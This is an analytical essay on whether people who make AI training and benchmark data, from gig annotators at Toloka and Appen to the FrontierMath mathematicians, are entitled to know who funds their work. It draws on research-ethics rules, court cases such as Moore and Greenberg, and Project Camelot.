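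Toloka's workers could often see which company had requested a task, but the task pages gave little information about its purpose. Workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh drew boxes around human bodies, described what people in short clips were doing, and uploaded pictures of their own faces. One task offered $0.50 for five photos and specified "Afro, Latino [or] Asian" heritage, because facial recognition tends to do worse on faces that are not white. Santosh, a worker in India who had done tasks for NTechLab, was concerned to learn what his work might have contributed to.

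Five African freelancers gave a slightly different account to The Continent, a newspaper. Laura, a South African quoted in *Toloka gig workers train AIs* (2024), said that nobody told them who the clients were. The two accounts are compatible if the client's name appeared only on some tasks, or where few people looked. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) said its own reporters could see the name because of a quirk of the platform. But even a clearly displayed name would have meant little to a worker who had never heard of NTechLab. Santosh would also have needed to know who NTechLab's customers were.

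Workers unintentionally helped expose the link. Jasper Jackson, an editor on the story, explains in GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* that workers had posted videos on YouTube and messages on Reddit and Facebook to show one another how to do the tasks. In one video from September 2023, the day's headlines appeared on the worker's phone, which helped the reporters establish that the task was done after the sanctions. If those workers had kept quiet about their tasks, as Outlier asks its contributors to do, the story might never have come out.

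Toloka told the Bureau that NTechLab and Tevian had their contract with its Russian subsidiary, and that none of its Swiss, EU or US companies had ever served the two firms or received money from them. It also said that the amount of work on the platform was immaterial while its Russian clients were moving to a separate service, and that it does not cooperate with companies that use it for unethical purposes. Yandex, the Russian technology company that then owned Toloka through its Dutch arm, confirmed that its Russian business was still working with NTechLab in March 2024. Toloka's answer was about sanctions law and did not explain why people in India labelling street footage could not find out what the footage was for.

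### Appen and the US military

The evidence against Appen is less direct. In February 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Appen had held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. Its reporters read contracts and spoke to gig workers and nine former Appen managers for the article, which also appears as the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). The contracts were for language projects, and one, worth $145,000, mentions the Rivet Joint, a US spy plane that can intercept communications from 150 miles away.

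Two contracts mention Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of Somali telephone conversations and transcriptions for building speech recognition systems. The other was for an Air Force research project on speech and audio technology for military applications. The United States has been fighting armed groups in Somalia since at least 2007, and the monitoring group Airwars estimates that US forces have killed between 93 and 170 civilians there.

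Ismail transcribed Somali recordings for Appen between 2015 and 2018 while living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya. He might hear two minutes of someone in a market, then an unrelated clip of someone worrying about security in the city. He and his friends asked one another what it was all about but never worked it out. Even the project manager was anonymous on Appen's platform. Hassan, who also worked on Somali projects, said Appen gave workers instructions for the tasks but never told them where the data was going.

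Nobody knows whether Ismail's recordings went to the military. The reporters say they could not match particular transcription tasks to particular contracts, and they found no evidence that either Somali contract was related to the spy plane. They write only that gig workers "may have been" working on military projects, but the article's headline is more definite, and other writers, including Dias, have repeated the headline's version as fact. There is good evidence that Appen sold Somali transcriptions to the US military, used Somali gig workers for transcription, and did not tell its gig workers that they might be working for the armed forces.

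Ismail's transcriptions may also have had no particular buyer when he typed them. Appen built up a catalogue of speech and text data, which it sold to developers of language software, and his work may have gone into it. Even so, Appen could have told him that armed forces were among its customers.

Appen's managers did not always know much more. Will, who ran teams of Somali workers, understood the technical aims of his projects but not always why a client wanted the data. He knew that some clients were military agencies and generally thought of the work as peaceful. Once, though, he felt that he was part of a war somewhere, and he could not get further answers. Appen did not respond to the Bureau's requests for comment, and one US military unit answered the Bureau's freedom of information request with 720 pages that were entirely blacked out.

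### What workers would have done

Krystal Kauffman acted on her suspicions. She had studied geology and joined Mechanical Turk in 2015 because she was recovering from health problems and needed to work from home. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) recalls being pleased to find tasks from a customer called GeoHIVE, which paid her to look for whales, nesting cranes and tortoises in satellite and aerial images. Several years after GeoHIVE first appeared on the platform, the instructions changed, and she had to mark border crossings. The examples in the new instructions were footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a desert.

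Kauffman did a few sets of 10 to 15 images, at 25 to 65 cents per set, and then stopped doing GeoHIVE's tasks because she thought someone would use the data to catch people. She and other workers looked into the company and found that it belonged to Maxar Intelligence, now called Vantor, which had contracts with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Kauffman does not know which of her labels, if any, went to either department. She writes that she would not knowingly have worked for them.

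Kauffman is the only worker in these cases on record as saying she would have refused. Santosh was concerned and some of the freelancers who spoke to The Continent were shocked, but none said in their published remarks that they would have turned the work down. Ismail said only that it is good to understand what one's work entails, and he remembered the pay as good. Any of them might have carried on. But Kauffman gave up paid work when she needed the money, which makes her account stronger evidence than that of the FrontierMath mathematicians who later said they weren't sure they would have contributed.

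She could also drop one customer and keep doing other tasks on Mechanical Turk. A refugee with a single source of tasks would face a harder choice, and learning the truth might do little except make him feel guilty. Joan Kinyua, who heads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, disagrees and wants companies to say who the work is for and what its purpose is, because people who find out afterwards that they have put others in danger keep blaming themselves.

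Kauffman proposes that platforms let workers opt out of projects for weapons or surveillance. Platforms already ask which devices people own and what music they like, and use the answers to decide who sees which task, so adding this question would take little effort. Kauffman accepts that some information has to stay secret, and the opt-out would not require anyone to name the client. Sorting the tasks would be harder. The tortoise and tyre-track tasks came from the same customer, so GeoHIVE would have had to label each new job honestly, and a vendor that sells from a catalogue would have to guess what its future buyers want.

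## Does research ethics require telling contributors who pays?

A physician who carries out a medical experiment on a patient in California must tell the patient who is funding it. Ismail, the refugee who transcribed Somali recordings for Appen, never learned who was buying them. Research ethics would entitle him to know only if its rules required disclosure of funding and he counted as a research participant. International medical codes require that disclosure, but the main American rule does not, and most people who make AI data are not research participants.

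### The parts of informed consent

Informed consent is free agreement by someone who knows and understands what matters to the decision. Ethicists usually divide it into disclosure, understanding and voluntariness, and any one of these can be missing when the others are present. A Toloka worker could read the name NTechLab on a task page without understanding what it meant. Someone with only one source of income may know who they are working for and still feel unable to refuse.

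The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the best-known code of medical research ethics, covers all these parts. It requires researchers to explain a study in plain language and make sure the person understands it before asking for consent. If the person depends on the researcher, as a patient depends on a doctor, someone independent must ask for consent instead.

American judges made voluntary consent a condition of human experiments in 1947, in the Nuremberg judgment against Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The World Medical Association adopted the first version of its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them their diagnosis. After the study became public, Congress set up a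 commission whose 1979 Belmont Report is still the ethical basis of the federal rules on human subjects research.

These texts grew out of concern about injury and deception in medicine, and they addressed funding only later. The World Medical Association did not add it to the list of things participants must be told until 2000.

### What participants must learn about the funder

The current Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to tell each potential participant about the study's "sources of funding" and "any potential conflicts of interest", along with its aims, methods and risks. Researchers must also disclose the funding and conflicts to the ethics committee that reviews the study, and again when they publish.

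The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) require researchers to tell participants who the sponsors are, "the nature and sources of funding for the research", and how any conflicts of interest will be managed. According to the commentary, an ethics committee may also require a disclosure that lets participants judge how serious a conflict is, for example when a researcher owns stock in the sponsoring company. In serious cases, CIOMS recommends that an independent health professional explain the conflict and that participants have time to think. Researchers report the amount of funding to the ethics committee but need not tell participants.

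Under the CIOMS standard, Epoch AI would have had to tell the FrontierMath mathematicians that OpenAI was paying, not just that an unnamed AI company was. Epoch would probably also have had to explain that it planned to test OpenAI's models and that OpenAI could see most of the answers. Epoch's web page for the 2025 Berkeley meeting comes close to this standard.

The main American rule is the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. Its section on informed consent, 45 CFR 46.116 (2019), lists nine basic things that researchers must tell every participant, including the purposes of the research, its foreseeable risks, and whom to contact with questions. A second list has nine more that they must disclose where appropriate. Neither list includes the funder's identity. The word "sponsor" appears only once in the section, in a sentence that forbids consent forms to release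 the sponsor and others from liability for negligence.

The section covers profit only from biospecimens, such as blood and tissue. Where appropriate, researchers must tell donors that someone may make money from their samples and whether the donors will get a share. No similar requirement applies to a participant's ideas or written answers.

The best argument for disclosing the funder under the Common Rule relies on a more general sentence in the same section, which requires researchers to provide "the information that a reasonable person would want to have" when deciding whether to take part. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research at an American institution, could decide that the funder's name is such information. The doubts that FrontierMath contributors expressed to Carina Hong about OpenAI's access would support that view. An IRB may let researchers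 omit items from the two lists in some low-risk studies, but it cannot exempt them from the reasonable-person standard unless it waives consent altogether.

In 2004, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) suggested that investigators consider including the source of funding in the consent document, and that IRBs consider how much detail participants need about it. The guidance is explicitly nonbinding.

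States can go further, because the Common Rule leaves their stricter laws in place. California law, for example, requires naming "the sponsor or funding source" of a medical experiment.

A participant in a medical study should be told who funds it under the Declaration of Helsinki and the CIOMS guidelines, but under the Common Rule this depends on the IRB and the state. The Declaration and the guidelines are not themselves law, and they cover medical and health-related research, so they don't apply to a mathematician writing number theory problems. The Common Rule has legal force and covers every academic field, so it is a better basis for deciding whether a contributor to AI data counts as a research participant.

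### Who is a human subject?

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). OpenAI funded FrontierMath, so the rule would not have covered the project unless a federal agency was also involved. Some institutions follow the same standards for all their research, but a company that buys data from a vendor is not required to.

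The activity must also be research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A benchmark with published results fits this definition well. If a developer buys a thousand chemistry problems to improve its next model and never publishes the work, that is probably product development rather than research. The definition also excludes operational activities in support of intelligence and defence, and each agency decides which of its activities qualify. The Pentagon could therefore have argued that labelling drone images for Project Maven was not research.

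Even in federally funded research, the Common Rule protects a contributor only if they are a human subject. The regulation defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom" an investigator obtains information, either by interacting with the person and using or analysing what they provide, or by obtaining private information that identifies them. Most of the argument over AI contributors concerns whether the information they provide is about them.

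Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, distinguish information about a worker from information that merely comes from one. The blood pressure readings a nurse records for a drug trial come from her but are about her patients. Similarly, someone who marks the nouns and verbs in a sentence provides information about the sentence.

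A mathematician who writes a benchmark problem is not a human subject. The problem is about mathematics, and the benchmark's makers analyse it to learn about AI models. They also hold information about her, such as her bank details, but they don't use it to produce general knowledge.

A small change in the analysis could make a contributor a human subject. In an earlier experiment that Kaushik and colleagues describe, some crowdworkers wrote questions about a passage for 15 cents each, while others earned 15 cents more for every question that fooled an AI model. The researchers compared the two groups' questions to see how the setup affected the workers' behaviour, which made the workers human subjects. The mathematicians at Epoch's Berkeley meeting had a very similar task, with a prize for each problem that an AI model could not solve. They would have been human subjects if someone had studied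 how the prize changed the way they wrote problems. It is hard to see how that would have changed their need to know about OpenAI.

Suppose five people rate whether a comment is offensive, and one disagrees with the rest. Researchers who take the majority's answer as the label are using the ratings to learn about the comment. The annotators become human subjects if the researchers investigate whether older annotators are more easily offended than younger ones, because the researchers are then studying the annotators.

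Preference ratings for RLHF are harder to classify. A physician who marks which of two replies has the correct dose gives information about medicine, while a person who marks which reply she likes better gives information about her own taste. A reward model is trained on such ratings to predict what people in general would like, which looks like studying a sample of people to learn about a population. But if the developer only wants a working model, the exercise would probably not count as research.

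A red-teamer's prompts and the model's replies are information about the model. If researchers also record and analyse her distress after each session to learn how the work affects testers, that information is about her, and she is a human subject for that part of the project. If a manager asks her the same questions only to decide who needs a day off, that does not make her a human subject.

Red-teaming data can also be used to study the testers, even if no one asks them how they feel. Kaushik and colleagues discuss a project by Xu and others in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Xu's team also classified the offensive language that people used. Although the project was meant to make the chatbot safer, someone with the full dataset could study which workers were most inclined to use particular kinds of abuse, or were best at it.

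A contributor can therefore be protected on one task and unprotected on the next while doing the same work, sometimes on the same website. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 58 per cent had used such studies to evaluate model outputs, 38 per cent to train models and 35 per cent to study behaviour or cognition. Someone who works for several of these researchers might get a full consent form from one and only instructions from another.

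### Splitting a study in two

Researchers can also escape review by dividing the work. One team collects answers from crowdworkers, uses them to train a model, and publishes the dataset with a code number in place of each worker's name. Its analysis is not about the workers, so it may not need IRB review. A second team downloads the dataset and studies the workers. It has never interacted with them and cannot identify them, so it may not need review either. If one team had done both, an IRB would have reviewed the whole project, including how the researchers treated the workers.

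This has happened, apparently without any intention to avoid review. Several groups published question-and-answer datasets with anonymous worker codes. Geva and colleagues then used these datasets for a study of the workers themselves, which began after the workers had written their questions. They showed that models trained on some workers' questions did worse on other workers' questions, and they trained models to predict which worker had written a text.

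Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the Common Rule's definition, so that publishing information about workers would count the same way as analysing it. A team could still fall outside the definition by keeping its data private and submitting the collection and the analysis as separate projects, so they also want IRBs to review related studies together. They admit that this is difficult in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after they have the data. Broad consent, in which people agree in advance to a range of future uses, raises the same difficulty.

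Neither change would help a contributor learn who funds the work. The mathematician would still not be a human subject, and the annotator would be protected by a rule that does not require disclosure of the funder.

### Should every contributor count as a subject?

Universities differ in how they interpret the rule. Under Whittier College's guidance, interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not be human subjects research, because the questions are about menus. Loyola University's much broader guidance has covered any project with results for publication in which researchers interact with participants through interviews, assessments, surveys or observations. An annotator might count as a subject at one university but not at the other.

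In 2021 Boaz Shmueli and colleagues argued for the broad reading, under which crowdwork for machine learning would generally be human subjects research. They also found that only 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers at leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 mentioned IRB review or an exemption from it. Many of the other 689 teams may not have needed a review, but readers usually had no way to tell whether they had broken any rules.

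Kaushik and colleagues reject the broad reading. They point out that researchers often label small amounts of data themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves. They argue that a crowdworker who does the same labelling should therefore count as an assistant to the research team. Otherwise every laboratory assistant who records a measurement would be a human subject too, which they consider absurd.

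The argument that contributors are part of the research team is convincing as a reading of the Common Rule, but it doesn't show that they need less information. A researcher who labels her own data knows what the project is for and usually who is funding it, while a crowdworker who does the same labelling may know neither. If contributors are part of the team, that is a reason to tell them what the rest of the team knows.

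A mathematician whose problem helps establish what a model can do has a better claim to be a research team's colleague than a glassblower who makes flasks for a chemistry department. The glassblower does not expect a list of the department's grants, and a defender of secrecy could argue that data workers need not be told more. Clients do treat many data workers more like the glassblower than like a co-author, but expert contributors supply part of the intellectual content of the work.

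Kaushik and colleagues argue that employment and workplace law should protect contributors who are not research subjects. It is unclear whether such law gives those contributors any right to learn the funder's name, especially since many of them are independent contractors.

### What conferences ask authors to report

Machine learning conferences have adopted checklists that cover both crowdworkers and human subjects, so authors can answer them without first deciding whether crowdworkers are human subjects. NeurIPS, one of the largest, asks whether a paper includes the full instructions given to participants and details of their pay. It also asks about risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether they obtained IRB approval or its equivalent.

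The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, asks similar questions in its checklist. It also asks how researchers recruited annotators, whether the pay was adequate for where the annotators live, and whether and how the researchers obtained consent. Under consent, it suggests discussing, for example, whether they explained to crowdworkers how they would use the data.

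ACL's checklist therefore comes closer than NeurIPS's to covering what contributors knew about the purpose of their work, but neither includes a question about whether they knew who was paying. NeurIPS requires authors to disclose their funding in the published paper, so readers can learn who funded the work even though the people who made its data may never have been told. Epoch put the FrontierMath contributors in this position when it disclosed OpenAI's funding in a footnote.

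An author can also answer "no" to many of these questions and give a reason. The checklists do more to make practices public than to prohibit them, and they do not cover data that companies buy and never write about.

### Doctors and researchers with a hidden interest

Courts have considered what people should be told about money when they contribute something valuable to research. The leading American case is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1990. John Moore had a rare leukaemia, and in 1976 his doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had already arranged to take parts of the spleen for research and did not tell him.

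Moore travelled from Seattle for further visits until 1983 because he believed he needed them for his health. At these visits Golde took blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Meanwhile, Golde developed a cell line from Moore's cells, which the university patented. A biotechnology company agreed to pay Golde and the university at least $330,000 over three years, and Golde acquired rights to 75,000 of its shares. Moore alleged that Golde concealed his financial interest even when Moore asked about the commercial value of his cells.

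The court held that, if these allegations were true, Moore could sue Golde for failing to disclose his interests. A doctor seeking consent to a procedure must reveal personal interests, "whether research or economic", that may affect his medical judgment. But the court rejected Moore's claim for conversion, the wrongful taking of someone's property, so he could not sue as the owner of the cells.

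Golde had argued that research on a spleen after its removal could not harm the patient. The court agreed when the doctor thinks of the research only after the operation. But if he already has it in mind, the court reasoned, it may influence his advice to operate, so the patient needs to know. The court also considered whether telling patients about money might distract them from their health, but decided that patients should judge their own interests.

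The point about timing applies well to AI data. Epoch knew about OpenAI's access while mathematicians were still writing, whereas Appen may not have had a buyer for Ismail's transcriptions when he typed them. It is reasonable to expect a vendor to disclose an existing interest, but much less reasonable to expect it to name a buyer it has not yet found.

This duty fits AI data work poorly, because Golde owed it as Moore's doctor, and Moore relied on his advice about an operation. The court held that the other defendants, including the university, a researcher and the companies, were not physicians and had no such duty of their own. Epoch and Mercor do not give medical advice. A contributor who negotiates a fee with a vendor normally understands that the vendor is looking after its own interests, even if she does not know what they are.

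A later case involved people who were not patients of the researcher. In *Greenberg vs. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2003), families and nonprofit groups sued over research on Canavan disease, a fatal genetic disorder that occurs most often in Ashkenazi Jewish families. They had approached the physician Reuben Matalon in 1987 and helped him search for the gene. According to *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hosp. Research Inst., Inc*, a summary by the law firm Horty Springer, people donated blood and tissue expecting the results to stay in the public domain. Matalon found the gene and patented it, and the hospital began charging royalties and granting exclusive licences.

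The donors lost on most points. According to LexPlug's case brief, *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc*, the court held that they had no property rights in the donated material and that researchers generally have no duty to disclose their economic interests to donors. The judge said Moore's case was different because Matalon was not treating the donors, and he feared that such a duty would force researchers to keep checking whether they had something new to disclose. He allowed a claim for unjust enrichment, under which someone who has unfairly kept a benefit may have to pay for it. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the donors were owed anything.

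*Greenberg* is the closer match to FrontierMath. People with something rare to offer gave it to a project they believed in, and later found that an institution had exclusive rights they had not expected. The ruling mostly counts against contributors. The court did let the unjust enrichment claim proceed, but FrontierMath's contributors would find that claim harder to make, because they were paid an agreed fee and the Canavan families gave their samples and time for nothing. Still, the judge's worry about constant checking is weak where the funder has signed a contract before recruitment begins. Courts elsewhere are also free to disagree with *Greenberg*, since it is one trial court's ruling on which claims could proceed.

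### Project Camelot

The closest precedent for an expert needing to know who is paying comes from social science. In 1964 the US Army began planning Project Camelot, a multimillion-dollar study of what causes revolutions and how governments can prevent them. The following year Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, asked Chilean academics to take part and concealed the Army's role.

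Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in Santiago, already knew about it from an invitation to a planning conference. He declined, partly because of the sponsor, and told Chilean colleagues what he had learned. Chilean newspapers and politicians protested, and the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, cancelled the project in July 1965, before fieldwork started.

Nutini wanted the Chileans' professional help, which is also what AI companies want from physicians and mathematicians. Nobody had asked the Chileans for their blood or planned to experiment on them. Galtung's refusal and Krystal Kauffman's decision to stop marking border crossings for GeoHIVE show what an expert can do with the information. The comparison between the Chileans and AI contributors is strongest for military work. A Chilean sociologist helping a foreign army study unrest in his own country had more reason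 for alarm than a mathematician whose problems went to OpenAI. His position was perhaps much the same as that of a Somali transcriber whose recordings might have gone to the US Air Force.

Project Camelot and later disputes over secret government research led American anthropologists to write down their obligations. In 1967 the American Anthropological Association adopted a statement that rejected deception and secrecy in research. The association's 1998 code required researchers to be open about their projects' purposes, potential impacts and sources of support with colleagues, the people they studied and anyone who provided information. The duty therefore covered contributors whether or not they were human subjects.

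A code like that requires an anthropologist who recruits other experts for an AI research project to tell them who is funding it. The code binds her as a member of her profession, but the AI company that hires her has made no such promise.

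## Why might contributors have a right to know, and when is secrecy justified?

Since research ethics protects few contributors, a right to know would have to rest on more general moral reasons. Four are worth testing: people should make their own choices, they have an interest in what their work helps bring about, they need certain facts to negotiate a fair deal, and deceiving them damages later research.

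### Choosing without a material fact

The argument from autonomy starts from the premise that adults may decide what to do with their own time, work and ideas. Someone who seeks their agreement but withholds a fact that would change their answer has partly made the decision for them. For some contributors, the client's name or the purpose of the work is such a fact, so a vendor that knows it should tell them before they agree.

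*Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) defends the second step with a pair of cases. In both, a researcher asks a volunteer to try a drug and discloses two risks. In the first case, she knows of no other risks, but in the second, she knows of a third and doesn't mention it. Both volunteers understand the same information, yet only the second one's consent seems invalid. Bromwich and Millum conclude that the fault lies in the researcher's control over what the volunteer gets to consider. They call it "fraudulent disclosure" when someone asking for consent withholds or misrepresents a fact she has reason to think would influence the decision, even if she means no harm.

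Bromwich and Millum give a real example from the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients in 1963. The doctor who obtained most of the consents called it a skin test because the team feared how patients would react to the word "cancer". Bromwich and Millum point out that this fear is evidence that the patients should have been told. Similarly, if a client stays anonymous because it expects people to turn down its work, that expectation suggests that its name is a material fact.

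But contributors are not patients, and in ordinary commerce people often withhold facts that would change the other party's decision. A collector who spots a first edition at a jumble sale doesn't usually tell the seller what it is worth. Anyone making the autonomy argument therefore needs to explain why a vendor owes a contributor more disclosure than the collector owes the seller.

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, argues that anyone who asks for consent, in medicine or elsewhere, has a duty to put the other person in a good enough position to choose. He compares this to the duty of officials who dig up hazardous waste. If a pedestrian takes a short cut through the site and is hurt, the officials can't defend themselves by saying that he chose the route unless they took reasonable steps to warn him. How much the duty requires depends on what it is reasonable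 to demand, given everyone's interests. If a fact would help the person being asked for consent decide, and there is no reason against telling her, she should hear it.

Data work often meets this test. The vendor usually knows who the client is and could easily tell the contributor. Unlike the seller at the jumble sale, who could have had the book valued, the contributor may have no way of finding out, and she may have signed an NDA that stops her from asking around.

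Accepting payment shows only that a contributor thought the work worth doing on the terms she knew, so the objection that contributors are owed nothing beyond their fee doesn't always hold. A singer who takes a good fee for a private party, and finds on arrival that it is a rally for politicians she detests, has grounds for complaint even if she keeps the money. But the fee may well be all that is owed to a contributor who doesn't care who the client is.

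Another objection is that contributors can ask who is paying for the work, or decline it. Epoch's director has said that Epoch disclosed its OpenAI funding to people who explicitly asked. But a mathematician who thinks she is working for a charity-funded research group has little reason to ask. The objection is much stronger when she knows that information is being withheld. If a task page states that the client wishes to remain anonymous, she can ask why, refuse the work, or accept the uncertainty.

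Bromwich and Millum require this kind of openness from researchers who have a good reason to withhold something, but they don't think openness always justifies withholding. Suppose a researcher signs a lucrative contract never to reveal a drug's risks, and tells every volunteer about the contract. They think she still acts wrongly, because she already owed the volunteers that information and was not free to promise secrecy. A sponsor's name matters less than a drug's risks, but the same reasoning weakens Epoch's excuse that its contract with OpenAI restricted what it could say.

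The hardest objection is that contributors' preferences differ too much for anyone to satisfy them all. One contributor refuses military work, another won't help a particular company, and a third might object to a client's record on animal testing. Bromwich and Millum consider a volunteer who has vowed never to support adulterers and asks whether the researchers have been faithful to their partners. The researchers may keep that private, but must say that they are doing so. In general, they should disclose the facts that participants often care about, plus anything they have reason to think matters to this person. For AI data, this would mean giving every contributor a short standard disclosure, even though it won't cover every unusual preference, and answering further questions honestly.

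### What the work helps to bring about

Krystal Kauffman stopped marking border crossings in satellite images because she thought someone would use the data to catch people. Apart from any harm to herself, she had an interest in what she was helping to bring about, and she could act on it only if she learned enough before handing over her labels. This argument from complicity doesn't depend on her being right about border enforcement, since an annotator who supports enforcement might want to know for the opposite reason.

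Dougherty discusses a research volunteer who wants no connection with tobacco companies. He thinks a researcher may have to tell the volunteer that a tobacco company funds the study, and he finds it plausible that the volunteer's consent is invalid if the researcher does not. He contrasts this with a politician who hides a campaign donation that the law requires him to publish. A neighbour invites the politician to dinner, though she would have shunned him if she had known about the donor. The politician has wronged the public, but he is not trespassing in the neighbour's house, because the duty to publish donations has nothing to do with her decision about whom to invite.

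A contributor is closer to the tobacco volunteer, because a client uses the contributor's work to build or test its product, whereas the politician's donor gets nothing from the dinner.

The usual reply is that factory workers seldom learn the end use of what they make. A man who grinds ball bearings doesn't know whether they will go into tractors or tanks, and few people think his employer has wronged him. The bearings suit thousands of machines, so the factory may not know where they will end up either, and that justifies the practice in a way that custom alone doesn't. If the factory took an order for bomb casings and let its workers believe they were making gas cylinders, the workers would have a real grievance.

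AI data includes both kinds of work. Transcriptions that go into a vendor's general catalogue, as Ismail's for Appen may have done, are like the bearings. The images that Google sent out for Project Maven are like the casings, because the client and the military purpose were settled before the labelling began. Contributors have the strongest claim to know when the use is specific, serious and already known to someone in the supply chain. Someone who labels pedestrians for a general-purpose dataset may have no better claim than the factory worker, although the factory worker at least knows who owns the factory.

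The reply that contributors are replaceable is weaker, because many people don't want to do something they think is wrong even if someone else would do it in their place. If Kauffman refuses to mark the tyre tracks, someone else probably will, so her refusal may change nothing. How much difference a contribution makes matters for judging its consequences, but contributors still have an interest in not taking part when the difference is small.

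### Price and risk

The client's identity can affect what the work is worth and what risks it might carry for the contributor. Suppose a mathematician would write a problem for a charity for $500 but would ask a large company for $1,500. If the company secretly commissioned the work through the charity, it would save $1,000 on each problem.

It's not obvious that she is entitled to the other $1,000. Buyers don't normally have to reveal the most they would pay, and a developer may buy farmland through an agent so that the last farmer can't hold out for a much higher price. The mathematician has a stronger complaint if she charged less as a kind of gift to the charity, because the company then received a gift she meant for someone else.

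The bargaining argument is stronger when secrecy puts the contributor at risk. A lawyer needs the client's name to avoid a conflict of interest, and mathematicians can now face a similar problem. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, required its second-round problem writers to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026 (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). A mathematician writing for a nonprofit with a hidden AI sponsor could arguably break such a promise without knowing it. A client can fairly keep its budget secret, but it has much less right to expose contributors to a risk that only the client knows about.

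On platforms with fixed rates, a worker who learns the client's name still can't negotiate. The name would help her mainly if she and other workers could use it to compare pay across vendors or organise, which many NDAs discourage.

### What happens when contributors find out

Some bioethicists defend informed consent as a way of protecting trust. As Eyal (2014) sets out their argument, people need to trust doctors and medical institutions if they are to seek advice and join studies, so it is usually wrong to endanger that trust. Deception, coercion and other breaches of informed consent seriously endanger it, which justifies the usual consent requirements.

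Makers of AI tests also depend on trust, because few people can write a good problem in a field like metric geometry. But there is little evidence that deception drives contributors away. Mathematicians still went to Epoch's Berkeley meeting a few months after the FrontierMath dispute, though nobody knows who stayed away. A year later, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) compared its project with earlier tests and noted that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to part of it. Mathematicians evidently remembered the dispute, but this doesn't show that they refused to take part.

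More seriously, a secret that never comes out damages nobody's trust, so the trust argument alone would let a company deceive contributors as long as it wasn't found out. The argument also treats future researchers as the injured party, when the contributor has the most obvious complaint. Its advantage is that it applies even if no contributor cares who the sponsor is, since readers of a benchmark also need to know who paid for it. Dougherty accepts openness as a separate ground for disclosure, because it builds public trust and helps people hold professionals to account, but he doesn't think breaching this duty invalidates anyone's consent.

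### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Suppose a recruiter knows that an AI company is paying for a benchmark. If a mathematician asks, she could say that no AI company is involved, or that the project belongs to an independent nonprofit, which is true but leaves out the sponsor. If the mathematician doesn't ask, she could leave the sponsor unmentioned.

The denial is a lie. It meets all the conditions in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, she intends to deceive, and she assures her listener that it is true. The answer about the nonprofit is misleading. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, explains misleading as saying something true that causes someone to infer something false. Philosophers still dispute whether lying is morally worse than misleading, a question listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's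 *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008).

Silence is harder to classify. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. He adds that deception can be inadvertent, and that it is deliberate only if the deceiver wants the person to reach that conclusion. By this definition, the recruiter's silence would deceive a mathematician who concludes that there is no commercial sponsor, but not one who has already guessed that there is.

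No published evidence shows that Epoch lied to its contributors about funding. Its silence probably helped lead some of them to a false conclusion, though nothing shows that anyone at Epoch wanted this. Figure Eight came closer to misleading workers when it gave them a true but partial reason for a task.

The four arguments apply differently to these acts. The autonomy argument counts against all of them if the recruiter has reason to think the fact is material, and Bromwich and Millum put withholding and misrepresenting in the same clause of their definition. But a lie also takes away the protection that asking would have given. Under the complicity argument, silence about a weapons project is as bad as a lie about one, because the contributor ends up equally involved. The bargaining argument rules out lies and half-truths about anything that affects the terms, but it rules out silence only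 about risks. Lies probably damage trust the most, although the FrontierMath dispute shows that silence alone can make people feel betrayed.

A vendor isn't at fault under any of these arguments for failing to mention what it doesn't know, but Bromwich and Millum make an exception for people who choose not to find out. If a vendor avoids asking an intelligence contractor what some aerial images are for so that it will have nothing to tell its workers, it is as much at fault as a vendor that asked and kept quiet.

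### Keeping test questions from leaking

The risk of leaks is a strong reason to hide a benchmark's problems and solutions, but not to hide its sponsor, because knowing that OpenAI paid for a number theory problem doesn't help anyone solve it. Contributors who must keep a problem secret also have a special interest in knowing who is already entitled to see it.

First Proof separated the two kinds of secrecy in February 2026. Its 11 organisers, all mathematicians, published ten questions from their own unpublished research. They posted encrypted proofs, each roughly five pages or less, on the project's website and released the readable versions about a week later, on 13 February. They took no funding for the project, and none of them worked for or advised an AI company while it was running. Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue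 a major challenge to AI* that papers about mathematicians using language models come almost entirely from the companies that make the models, and read a bit like advertising.

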